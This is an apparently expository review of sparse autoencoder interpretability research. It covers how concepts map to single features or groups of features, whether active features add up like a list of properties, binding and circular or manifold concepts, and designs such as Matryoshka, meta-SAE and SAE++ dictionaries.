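Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary F1, and setting β = 0.5 makes false alarms count for more than missed cases. When features are combined with OR, one feature may detect a case that another misses, but a false alarm from any feature remains in the combined result.

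For example, suppose that a concept is present in images 1 to 6 out of 12, and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Images in which it is on | F1 | F with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| D | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

One-to-one matching picks feature A, with an F1 of 0.77. The group method with β = 0.5 proceeds as follows:

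1. It picks B, which has the highest score in the last column.
2. It crosses off images 1, 2 and 3, which B has found. Images 4, 5 and 6 remain.
3. It scores every feature again, this time only on how well it picks out the remaining images. C now scores 0.79 and A scores 0.32, while B and D score zero, so it adds C.
4. It checks that the group has improved. B and C together are on in images 1 to 6 and in image 9, which gives an F1 of 0.92, up from 0.67 for B alone.
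5. No images remain, so another feature can't improve the group, and the search stops.

The three features with the best individual scores are B, A and D. Their combined F1 is only 0.77, because A and D mostly find images that B already finds. Selection by ordinary F1 would have started with A and kept the false alarms in images 7 and 8, giving a final F1 of 0.80.

Like the chess reconstruction score, an OR group misses concepts that require several features to be on at once. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a "striped belly" that the SAE has divided into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. This concept is an AND of the two features. An OR would also respond to a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. The paper's formula for the final score shows AND, but its algorithm uses OR, so the results don't show how well AND groups would do.

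### Groups of up to three features

Klotz and colleagues found that matching concepts to groups of up to three features beat one-to-one matching for all four SAE designs they tested, on both kinds of concept and with both vision models. Selecting with β = 0.5 usually worked best. On the bird attributes, groups improved on single features more with DINOv2 than with CLIP, because DINOv2's one-to-one scores were low at every dictionary size.

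Even so, all the designs stayed well below a linear probe trained on the original image vectors. The ordering was the same in the language models, where the groups were far larger. Some of the remaining gap may come from concepts that need an AND or more than three features, and some from information the SAE lost.

Objects were easier to match than bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the objects being fewer and more distinct. Some bird attributes differ only in where a colour appears. The group matched to "orange upperparts" picked out orange birds, but in three of its four top images the orange was on the underside. The dictionary seems to represent the colour without its location, although the labels specify both.

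The size of the dictionary limits how well three features can match an attribute. Most of these SAEs allow about 32 active features per image. With 128 features in the dictionary, the average feature is on in a quarter of all images, which is too often for a precise match to a rare attribute. With 4,096 features, the average feature is on in fewer than one image in a hundred, so it would take roughly 13 of them to cover the average bird attribute, which is present in about one image in ten. Some features are on much more often than others, but these averages may help explain why the matching scores for two of the designs peaked at 256 or 512 features on the bird attributes and then fell.

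### Can a large enough group fit anything?

A dictionary of 4,096 features contains about 11 billion possible groups of three, and some of them will match almost any list of labels reasonably well by chance. If a group scores higher than any single feature, that doesn't by itself show that the concept is divided among the features in the group.

Klotz and colleagues control for this mainly by repeating the whole search on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracting its score. The untrained SAE's score rises steadily with dictionary size, so a larger choice of features improves the match even when the SAE has learned nothing. The untrained SAE can also use groups of three, so the subtraction removes much of the advantage that comes merely from combining features. Groups still beat single features after the subtraction. The control is fairly demanding because the untrained SAE still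 receives image vectors from a fully trained vision model, and those vectors contain information about the birds.

The greedy search and the limit on group size also make a lucky match less likely. The search scores each feature at most three times, so it examines about 12,000 candidates instead of billions. Klotz and colleagues chose a limit of three because larger groups brought little further improvement. When they raised the limit to 20 for one SAE, half of the bird attributes ended up with five features or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They consider an attribute poorly learned by the SAE if it needs more than ten features. Adding features without checking what they contribute is harmful. In one SAE with 2,048 features, groups of up to ten built by the greedy search scored 0.40 above the untrained control on objects, while the ten best individual features scored 0.16.

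The most direct protection against overfitting is to choose the group of features on one set of examples and score it on another. *SAEBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues both do this, so memorised training examples can't explain why scores in language models rise as features are added. Klotz and colleagues do not describe a separate set of images for scoring the matches. Their comparison with an untrained SAE only partly makes up for this, because a trained SAE may have more varied features and therefore more ways to fit the labels by accident.

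Testing on held-out data doesn't rule out misleading cues, because a cue that happens to accompany the concept in this dataset does so in the test half too. The features that detect text length and punctuation passed their tests on new examples. To catch this error, researchers have to change the concept while keeping the cues that usually accompany it the same.

### Changing one attribute at a time

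Klotz and colleagues built such a test with an image-editing model. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether the breast is plain or spotted. They also made 2,534 pairs from photographs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object removed from the second picture. People checked every scene pair in the final set, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later sample suggested that about a tenth of the unflagged bird pairs were faulty.

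The test uses the groups already matched on ordinary images. It counts a group as on if any of its features is on, and records +1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score, called TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where Δ_add is the average change in the group for the attribute that the edit adds, and Δ_rem the average change for the attribute that it removes. Suppose that 100 edits turn a plain breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "plain" group switches off in 40 pairs and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.30, and the score is 0.85. The maximum is 2 for birds, and 1 for objects because those edits only remove things. Untrained SAEs and random activations score close to zero.

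A better match on ordinary images did not always come with a better response to the edits. With CLIP and the bird attributes, the two scores rose and fell together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes). For TopK SAEs, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked in small dictionaries and then dropped sharply. On objects, the matching scores of all four designs rose and then levelled off at 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that size, the response to edits got worse for every design except Matryoshka, whose response scores were lower overall.

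Klotz and colleagues also compared the two scores across all their CLIP SAEs. For birds, SAEs with better matches responded better to edits. For objects, the two scores were almost unrelated for groups of features, and SAEs with better single-feature matches tended to respond worse when the object disappeared.

One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four pictures related to tennis, one of which showed no ball. Such a feature scores well on ordinary photographs because tennis pictures usually contain a ball, but it can stay on when an edit removes the ball and leaves the player and racket. A larger dictionary has room for more features that respond to particular kinds of scene, and the matching procedure can't distinguish them from features for the object itself. This would explain the pattern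 for objects, although the paper doesn't test it directly. The decline in large dictionaries was milder with DINOv2, so the decline also depends on the vision model.

The groups also sometimes change state when an edit leaves their own attribute alone. Klotz and colleagues found that this happened in about 12 per cent of cases for objects and 21 per cent for birds, which they describe as low. Random changes in both directions cancel out in TAPAScore, so they can't inflate it much, but a group that switches on or off in one of every five unrelated edits does not yet reliably indicate a single attribute.

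## Do active features add up like a list of properties?

A combination of features usefully describes a concept only if those features behave the same way whatever else is present. But in the edited bird pictures, changing one attribute switched the features for an unrelated attribute on or off in about a fifth of cases. Language models allow a simpler test, because a researcher can give an object a new property by adding one adjective.

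Painting a shovel yellow doesn't stop it being a shovel. We might therefore expect the features that are active for "yellow shovel" to be roughly those for "yellow" together with those for "shovel". Nikolai Bolik, Lennart Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak test this *union-of-properties* hypothesis in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If *S* is the set of features with an activation above zero, the hypothesis is

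$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

This can fail if the combination loses features that were active for one of its parts, or gains features that were active for neither.

### Artificial concepts and natural text

Bolik and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial activations, where they knew every concept. They placed up to 100 concepts in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs on random sums of them. For pairs of concepts, they compared the set of features active on the combined input to the union of the sets active on each concept alone. They mainly used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the union contains ten features and the combined input activates eight of them and no others, the similarity is 0.8.

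Most scores were between 0.8 and 1.0. Narrow SAEs scored lower, mainly because they lost features, and they rarely gained unexpected ones. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 concepts, very small dictionaries failed, and scores rose sharply as the number of features approached the number of concepts.

A high score doesn't prove that an SAE has separated the concepts. A dictionary in which the same few features were on for every input would also satisfy the rule, and Bolik and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in some of their smallest dictionaries. The artificial concepts also occurred independently of one another, which makes training less likely to produce merged features than it is with real text.

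For natural text, they took 30,000 short snippets from the Pile, a large public text collection, and grouped those whose words activated many of the same features. The groups were often easy to name. One contained news about political conferences, and the words with the most shared features were often the host cities. Another contained the openings of encyclopedia pages that list the meanings of a name. All of these included the phrase "may refer to", but the overlap was greatest on the names, which were all different. The examples suggest that the sets of active features contain meaningful information, but nobody scored the groups against those that ordinary activation vectors would produce.

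### Categories and typical members

If an active set were a list of properties, similar objects should share many features. Bolik and colleagues tested this with categories such as "bird", their members, and ratings from 1970s psychology studies of how typical each member is. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ...", measured the overlap between active sets, and sorted the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then repeated this using the directions of the activation vectors instead of the active sets.

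They scored agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 270M, the smallest of the five Gemma models they tested, the activation vectors reached 0.47 at their best layer and the main SAE reached 0.42. Of the 35 SAEs across eight models, 31 had a lower peak score than the vectors they were trained to reconstruct. The four exceptions came from the three largest Gemma models, and all were versions that allow the most active features.

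Typicality was even harder to recover from the active features. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the active set for "robin" might overlap more with the set for "bird" than the set for "penguin" does. But rankings by overlap were nearly uncorrelated with human rankings. Rankings from the activation vectors were hardly better, so the SAE can't have lost information about typicality that was plain in those vectors. The overlap measure also doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active, so it would miss the difference if "robin" activated a bird feature more strongly than "penguin" did.

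### Adding adjectives to a noun

The most direct test used 200 nouns with five compatible adjectives each. Bolik and colleagues started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel", added the adjectives one at a time, and recorded the active features at the noun. They then calculated what share of the noun's original features had switched off:

$$\text{lost-feature rate} = \frac{|S(\text{shovel}) \setminus S(\text{yellow shovel})|}{|S(\text{shovel})|}$$

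For example, if 80 features are active for "shovel" and 28 of them are off for "yellow shovel", the rate is 35 per cent. The union rule predicts a rate near zero. The measured rates were typically between 20 and 60 per cent. They were lowest in the early layers and levelled off at around 50 per cent in the deeper ones, even with a single adjective. Going from one adjective to five raised them by roughly 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually turned off the most features.

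Bolik and colleagues suggest that the first adjective turns a bare noun into a description, which later adjectives only extend. The cause may also simply be word position. The noun comes directly after "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a feature for "first word after an article" should switch off. The first adjective would cause most of that loss. A useful control would be to insert a word that doesn't describe the object and count how many features switch off anyway.

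TopK SAEs can't satisfy the union rule because they keep the same number of features active on every input. If "shovel" already fills all *k* places, each new feature for "yellow" has to replace an old one. The SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, are TopK SAEs. The Gemma and Mistral SAEs can activate more features when an input contains more, although their training still discourages activating many at once. They lost features at rates similar to those of the GPT-2 SAEs, so the fixed limit isn't the main cause of the loss.

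### Weak features and suppressed features

A feature can be off because its weighted sum is just short of the threshold, which means the activation vector has only a small component in the feature's direction. It can also be off because the sum is strongly negative, which means the vector points away from that direction. Bolik and colleagues interpret this second case as suppression. They also applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to check whether each lost feature had been active there. The last column below describes the lost features that had been.

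| Model | Lost features that were active in an earlier layer | Their weighted sum at the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | Usually peaks at 50 to 80% in the middle layers | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | Similar peak in the middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 40% at all depths | More often near zero than negative |
| Mistral 7B | About 80% | Almost all negative |

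In Gemma 3 270M, about 80 per cent of these features were near zero at the noun and only a few were negative. Most had therefore faded, and a small change could have kept some of them on. Mistral's result looks like the opposite, though part of the difference may come from the definition of "near zero". The Gemma SAEs have learned thresholds above zero, so an inactive feature can count as near zero whether its sum is slightly positive or slightly negative. Mistral's features switch on as soon as the sum is positive, so an inactive one counts only if its sum is between −0.1 and 0.

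Two familiar explanations, interference and absorption, account for only part of the loss. In interference, the directions added by the adjective happen to reduce the weighted sums of other features. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random combinations of feature directions to the noun's activation vector. In the Gemma models, this could cause losses of a similar size, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives cause the largest losses in deeper layers. In absorption, a specific feature takes over from a general one. But the Gemma SAEs use a training method that discourages absorption, and their loss rates followed the same general pattern as those of other SAEs.

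### Which property belongs to which object

Even a perfect union would leave out some of what a sentence means. "A yellow shovel and a red bucket" and "a red shovel and a yellow bucket" contain the same four properties, so their unions would be identical. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is the problem of *binding*. The same problem arises in chess, where separate features for "white knight", "black bishop", "f3" and "g4" would not show which piece stands where. A feature for "white knight on f3" solves the problem, but a model would need one for every pair of piece and square.

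Adding activation vectors has the same limitation as taking the union of sets. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a model adds a duck vector **x** to a capybara vector **y**, the result is the same as for a capybara perched on a duck. One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

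$$\mathbf{r} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$$

The matrices *A* and *B* are fixed and can be thought of as two different rotations. Swapping the animals now changes **r**. A reader can also recover which animal is in each role. If **v** is the direction for "duck", the dot product of **r** with *A***v** is large when the duck is on top, and the dot product with *B***v** is large when it is underneath.

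An SAE trained on such sums would tend to learn two features for "duck", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. A concept could then look split even though the model treats its versions as the same thing in different places. Transformers could easily produce echoes because their attention layers copy information from one word to another by multiplying it by a matrix and adding the result. The copy of "yellow" added to the word "shovel" may therefore lie in a different direction from the original on the word "yellow".

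This kind of binding can't explain why the noun loses features, however, because adding a transformed "yellow" to "shovel" leaves the "shovel" part intact. If the model multiplied the two vectors instead, each pair of concepts would get its own direction, and the noun's original direction would no longer appear separately. With *m* concepts there are *m*² possible pairs, and many would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give "inspiring architecture" as an example of a rare pair of fairly common concepts. They also point to a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023, which had separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in texts about poetry, but no general preposition feature. Absorption and splitting could also produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence for multiplication.

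A model might also bind by reference, giving "yellow" and "shovel" one pair of matching tags and "red" and "bucket" another. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence of such tags in language models. The tags only have to differ between pairs in the same text and could be almost random across texts, so there may be no stable direction for an SAE feature to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and it isn't known how much language models rely on any of these schemes.

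### Concepts that fill a circle or a curve

The union rule also assumes that each property is either present or absent along its own line, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional concept as *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be separate one-dimensional concepts if they vary independently, but the coordinates of a point on a circle can't, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

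Engels and colleagues looked for such concepts by grouping SAE features with similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in circles, in the right order. They also asked larger models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. When they moved only the position on the circle to that of another day and set everything else to its average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. The models therefore use the circle for this task. But the researchers found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such concepts are rare or their method missed them.

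A sparsity penalty on total activation explains why an SAE covers a circle with many features. Suppose a circle has radius 1 and the dictionary has four features, pointing up, down, left and right. A point halfway between "up" and "right" needs two active features with a total activation of 1.41. A fifth feature pointing straight at it needs an activation of only 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on points from a circle can lower their loss slightly by adding features in this way, and warns that this may leave fewer features for rarer concepts.

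In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied *manifolds* in Llama 3.1 8B, which are curves or curved surfaces along which a concept such as temperature, colour or age varies. An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a few features that are active together everywhere on it, or could divide it into regions with a feature for each. The five kinds of SAE they trained did something in between, spreading each manifold over many overlapping features. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. "The year is 1987" is then "ends in 7" AND "the 1980s". Going from 1987 to 1988 replaces "ends in 7" with "ends in 8" instead of adding a feature, so the union rule doesn't describe how the active set changes.

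It is also hard to tell which features belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best features for each of three manifolds and tried to sort the nine back into their groups. Grouping them by similarity of direction failed, although it had worked for the weekday circle in GPT-2. Grouping them by which features tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, worked better. The test was small, but the same approach also found a group that nobody had labelled in advance, for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

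A curve that fits the activations doesn't prove that the model uses every point on it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the points between days on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta's team found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama 3.1 8B predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

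When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day. This makes the days of the week look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous range, and a dictionary with one feature for each day could describe them well. The team hasn't tested continuous concepts such as colour, where intermediate values are more likely to mean something.

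They also found that the effects of the day and the preceding text on the activations add up fairly well. They took web texts ending in the name of a day, swapped in the other six, and compared the activations. The preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days by a similar amount in the same direction. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Activation vectors can therefore be roughly additive even when the sets of active features are not, because a shift that preserves the days' arrangement can still push a feature's weighted sum below its threshold.

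## Can a different dictionary give abstract concepts their own features?

SAEs trained on the same chess model can divide a concept such as check differently, so whether an abstract concept has one feature or several may depend on the dictionary as much as on the model. Researchers have compared dictionaries of different sizes and designed new kinds of SAE to keep general concepts from being split across several features.

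### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find the basic units of a model's computation. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into simpler ones).

They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared them by *stitching*, which means moving features from one SAE into another. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. The method works as follows:

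1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the feature in the smaller one whose direction is most similar, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, add the feature to the smaller SAE. This usually lowers the reconstruction error, so the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked.
3. If the similarity is above 0.7, adding the feature usually raises the error, because the SAE now represents the same information twice. Instead, remove the similar features from the smaller SAE and put the matching group from the larger one in their place.

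The SAE with 768 features lacked some of the features found by the SAE with 1,536. Adding all the features that were unlike any of its own lowered the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 where this feature was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

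The swaps in step 3 mostly replaced a few features with a larger number of more specific ones, with fewer active at a time. Some features in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, which suggests that training had combined simpler features. The team found a similar pattern in two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, but there the threshold separating new features from familiar ones was a similarity of 0.4. Similarity varies continuously, so the number of "new" features depends partly on the threshold researchers choose.

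### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

To test whether SAE features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was trained to rebuild each direction from about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

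A language model then read descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss information, while larger ones contain more combinations. The team concluded that no single size gives a complete set of atomic features.

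The model may still have a unit for Einstein even if the SAE's Einstein direction can be divided into parts, because absorption would produce the same result, as it did when the feature for "short" took in the direction for "starts with S". The capital E among Einstein's parts looks like an example. Suppose the model has one direction for "scientist" and a perpendicular one for "Einstein", and the SAE merges them in equal amounts. A meta-SAE that has only the "scientist" direction can then recover half of the merged direction's squared length. The real meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of the other 45 per cent could be specific to individual features.

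*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise concludes that these tests do not establish how SAE features relate to the model's own units. The meta-SAE analyses the dictionary's directions but does not test how the model uses them. A more direct test would replace the Einstein direction with the sum of its parts and check whether the model could still answer questions about Einstein.

### Nested dictionaries

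If absorption causes much of the problem, a training objective that discourages absorption should help. Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda, who both worked on the stitching paper, tried this with a different team. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest contained the first 2,048 features, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activations without help from the features outside it:

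$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2$$

Here 𝓜 is the list of dictionary sizes. The full objective also has a term that keeps features from going unused. The first 2,048 features are used in all five reconstructions, so training pushes them to represent things that are useful on many inputs.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature and only a larger one contains the "short" feature. On the word "short", the activation vector is **g** + **s**. The smallest dictionary reconstructs **g** with a squared error of 1 if the general feature is on, but reconstructs nothing, with an error of 2, if absorption switches that feature off. With an L1 penalty weight of 0.1 at both levels, absorption reduces the penalty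 by less than 0.2. This is smaller than the added error of 1, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

On artificial data with a hierarchy of 20 concepts, a standard SAE with 20 features showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the concepts with little overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. A meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55 per cent in the BatchTopK ones, so the Matryoshka features shared fewer parts.

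The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70 per cent versus 72 per cent) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the faults of large SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are "not fundamental limitations".

However, in an appendix to the same paper, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage on the chess team's two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. They did about as well as other designs when up to 150 features were active, and slightly worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues note that 150 active features is a lot for a model with only 512 numbers per vector. This may explain the decline, but not why coverage failed to improve with fewer active features, where a method that protects general concepts should have helped. The first-letter test is also unusually favourable to Matryoshka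 SAEs, because first letters are an extreme case of absorption.

Matryoshka training also makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries are in effect very small SAEs, which tend to mix correlated concepts. In the "short" example, the smallest dictionary can lower its error further by tilting its "starts with S" feature slightly towards **s**. They found that adjusting the weight of each level in the objective improved the balance between absorption and hedging but did not eliminate either.

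Researchers have to choose these weights, as well as the number and sizes of the levels. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, the reconstructions disturbed the language model less but absorption increased. Using three levels instead of five had much the same effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the features harder for a language model to describe. Where a general concept appears in a Matryoshka dictionary therefore depends on these choices as well as on the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that features within one level can still be redundant or merged, and that the method doesn't guarantee the same features in a second training run.

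### A second level of features

Leask's team used a meta-SAE to take features apart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, use a similar arrangement to group features under more general concepts in multimodal models, which accept both images and text. A first SAE with 20,000 features learns to rebuild the model's activations, and a second with 10,000 features learns to rebuild the first one's feature directions. Each first-level feature then belongs to the second-level feature most active on its direction. In one example, features for trucks and jeeps belong to a second-level feature for vehicles.

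The two SAEs train together, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1(\text{activations}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_2(\text{first-level directions})$$

where α sets the weight of the second level. Each term includes a reconstruction error and, in some versions, a sparsity penalty. The second term also changes the first-level directions, making them easier to rebuild from shared parts. When the team prevented this influence, the score for coherent groups on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 0.778 to 0.633.

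To calculate that score, Zhao and colleagues represented each first-level feature by an average of image vectors from a separate vision model, giving more weight to images on which the feature was more active. A group's score is the average cosine similarity between its members. SAE++ had the highest average score in all twelve combinations of three models and four image collections. Because the designs form groups differently, the team also replaced each design's groups with ones made by the same clustering method. The table shows the four cases they tested both ways. COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes.

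| Model and images | SAE++, own groups | Matryoshka, own groups | SAE++, same clustering | Matryoshka, same clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.703 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-VL, COCO | 0.980 | 0.461 | 0.933 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 3, ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.687 | 0.722 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3, COCO | 0.891 | 0.702 | 0.852 | 0.787 |

SAE++ leads in every row, but the Matryoshka scores change so much with the grouping method that they are weak evidence about the features themselves. Groups of near-duplicates also score highly. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, the median SAE++ group scored 0.9999, so its members responded to almost the same average image. Features for different concepts, such as trucks and jeeps, should be less similar than that. Only 162 of the 10,000 second-level features had two or more members in this case, and half of those groups had four members or fewer.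 Many of these groups may contain several copies of one specific concept instead of different concepts that belong under a general one.

The steering experiment is better evidence, because it tests whether a group affects the model's output. Zhao and colleagues chose ten second-level concepts at random and 100 COCO images for each. While Qwen3-VL described an image, they either strengthened or weakened all the first-level features in a group. Four language models then judged whether the concept had appeared in the description or disappeared from it. These are the average success rates:

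| What the researchers steered | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random concept | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matching Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single first-level feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The group did better than its best single feature on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant across the ten concepts. Steering with the group changed mentions of unrelated concepts about as rarely as the other methods did, although most of those concepts seldom appeared in the descriptions anyway. But the best single feature achieved more than 80 per cent of the group's improvement over no steering. Some of the remaining difference could come from stronger steering, since the group adds several similar directions at once.

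SAE++ also doesn't give an abstract concept its own feature in the sense that coverage measures. The second-level encoder takes feature directions as input, not an image's activations, so "vehicle" has no activation of its own on a photograph of a truck. Researchers detect or steer "vehicle" through the first-level features assigned to it. In practice, the second level is a learned list of which features to read together, and the steering result supports reading several rather than one.

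### Are there true units to find?

This evidence may mean that models have definite units and that a better SAE will find them. Matryoshka training supports this view, since one change to the objective removed most of the absorption of first-letter features with a small loss in reconstruction. Experiments with artificial concepts also support it, but the experimenters built true units into the data, so the results don't show whether a language model has any.

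On the other reading, "scientist", "physicist" and "Einstein" are all reasonable units, and the right level of detail depends on the task. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task. A feature for Einstein might be the best choice for finding texts about him, but steering a model with it might also push the output towards Germany or physics.

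Comparing SAE++ with *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) strengthens this second reading. Levinson also trained a meta-SAE alongside a main SAE, but penalised the main SAE when its directions were easy to rebuild from shared parts, whereas SAE++ encourages this. On GPT-2 Large, Levinson's penalty reduced the average correlation between active features by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. A stronger penalty made both the correlations and the error worse. The two teams used opposite methods, and each reported an improvement by its own measure. The models and measures differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that what counts as better depends on the goal.

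One of Levinson's examples has the same ambiguity. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the new one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". Levinson counts this as separating two meanings that the ordinary SAE had blended, but if the concept of interest were the word itself, the same change would be feature splitting.

If true units exist, independent training runs should find the same ones. The evidence is mixed. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of features in a GPT-2 SAE had a close match in another SAE of the same size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when training is repeated from a different random starting point. Dictionary size may explain part of the difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match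 in a second run fell from 91.8 per cent in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5 per cent in one of 32,768. But about half of the features in the 32,768-feature dictionary also had matches in every larger dictionary, which is hard to explain if the choice of features is arbitrary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller number in almost none. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed because they are active less often.

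The stable features also tended to be more abstract. A language model's descriptions mentioned phrases for 32.0 per cent of the stable features and 4.1 per cent of the unstable ones, while descriptions of the unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words. This gives some support to the view that SAEs can find real general concepts, though a phrase is far less abstract than the concept of a fork in chess.

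Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although the directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space, so the features were not simply noise. In a plane, for example, any two perpendicular directions can describe every point, so one run may find one pair and the next run another. The team reproduced this with artificial data that contained true directions, and the SAEs recovered the region but not the directions within it. Disagreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence that no true units exist, since they may exist in a form that an SAE can't identify.

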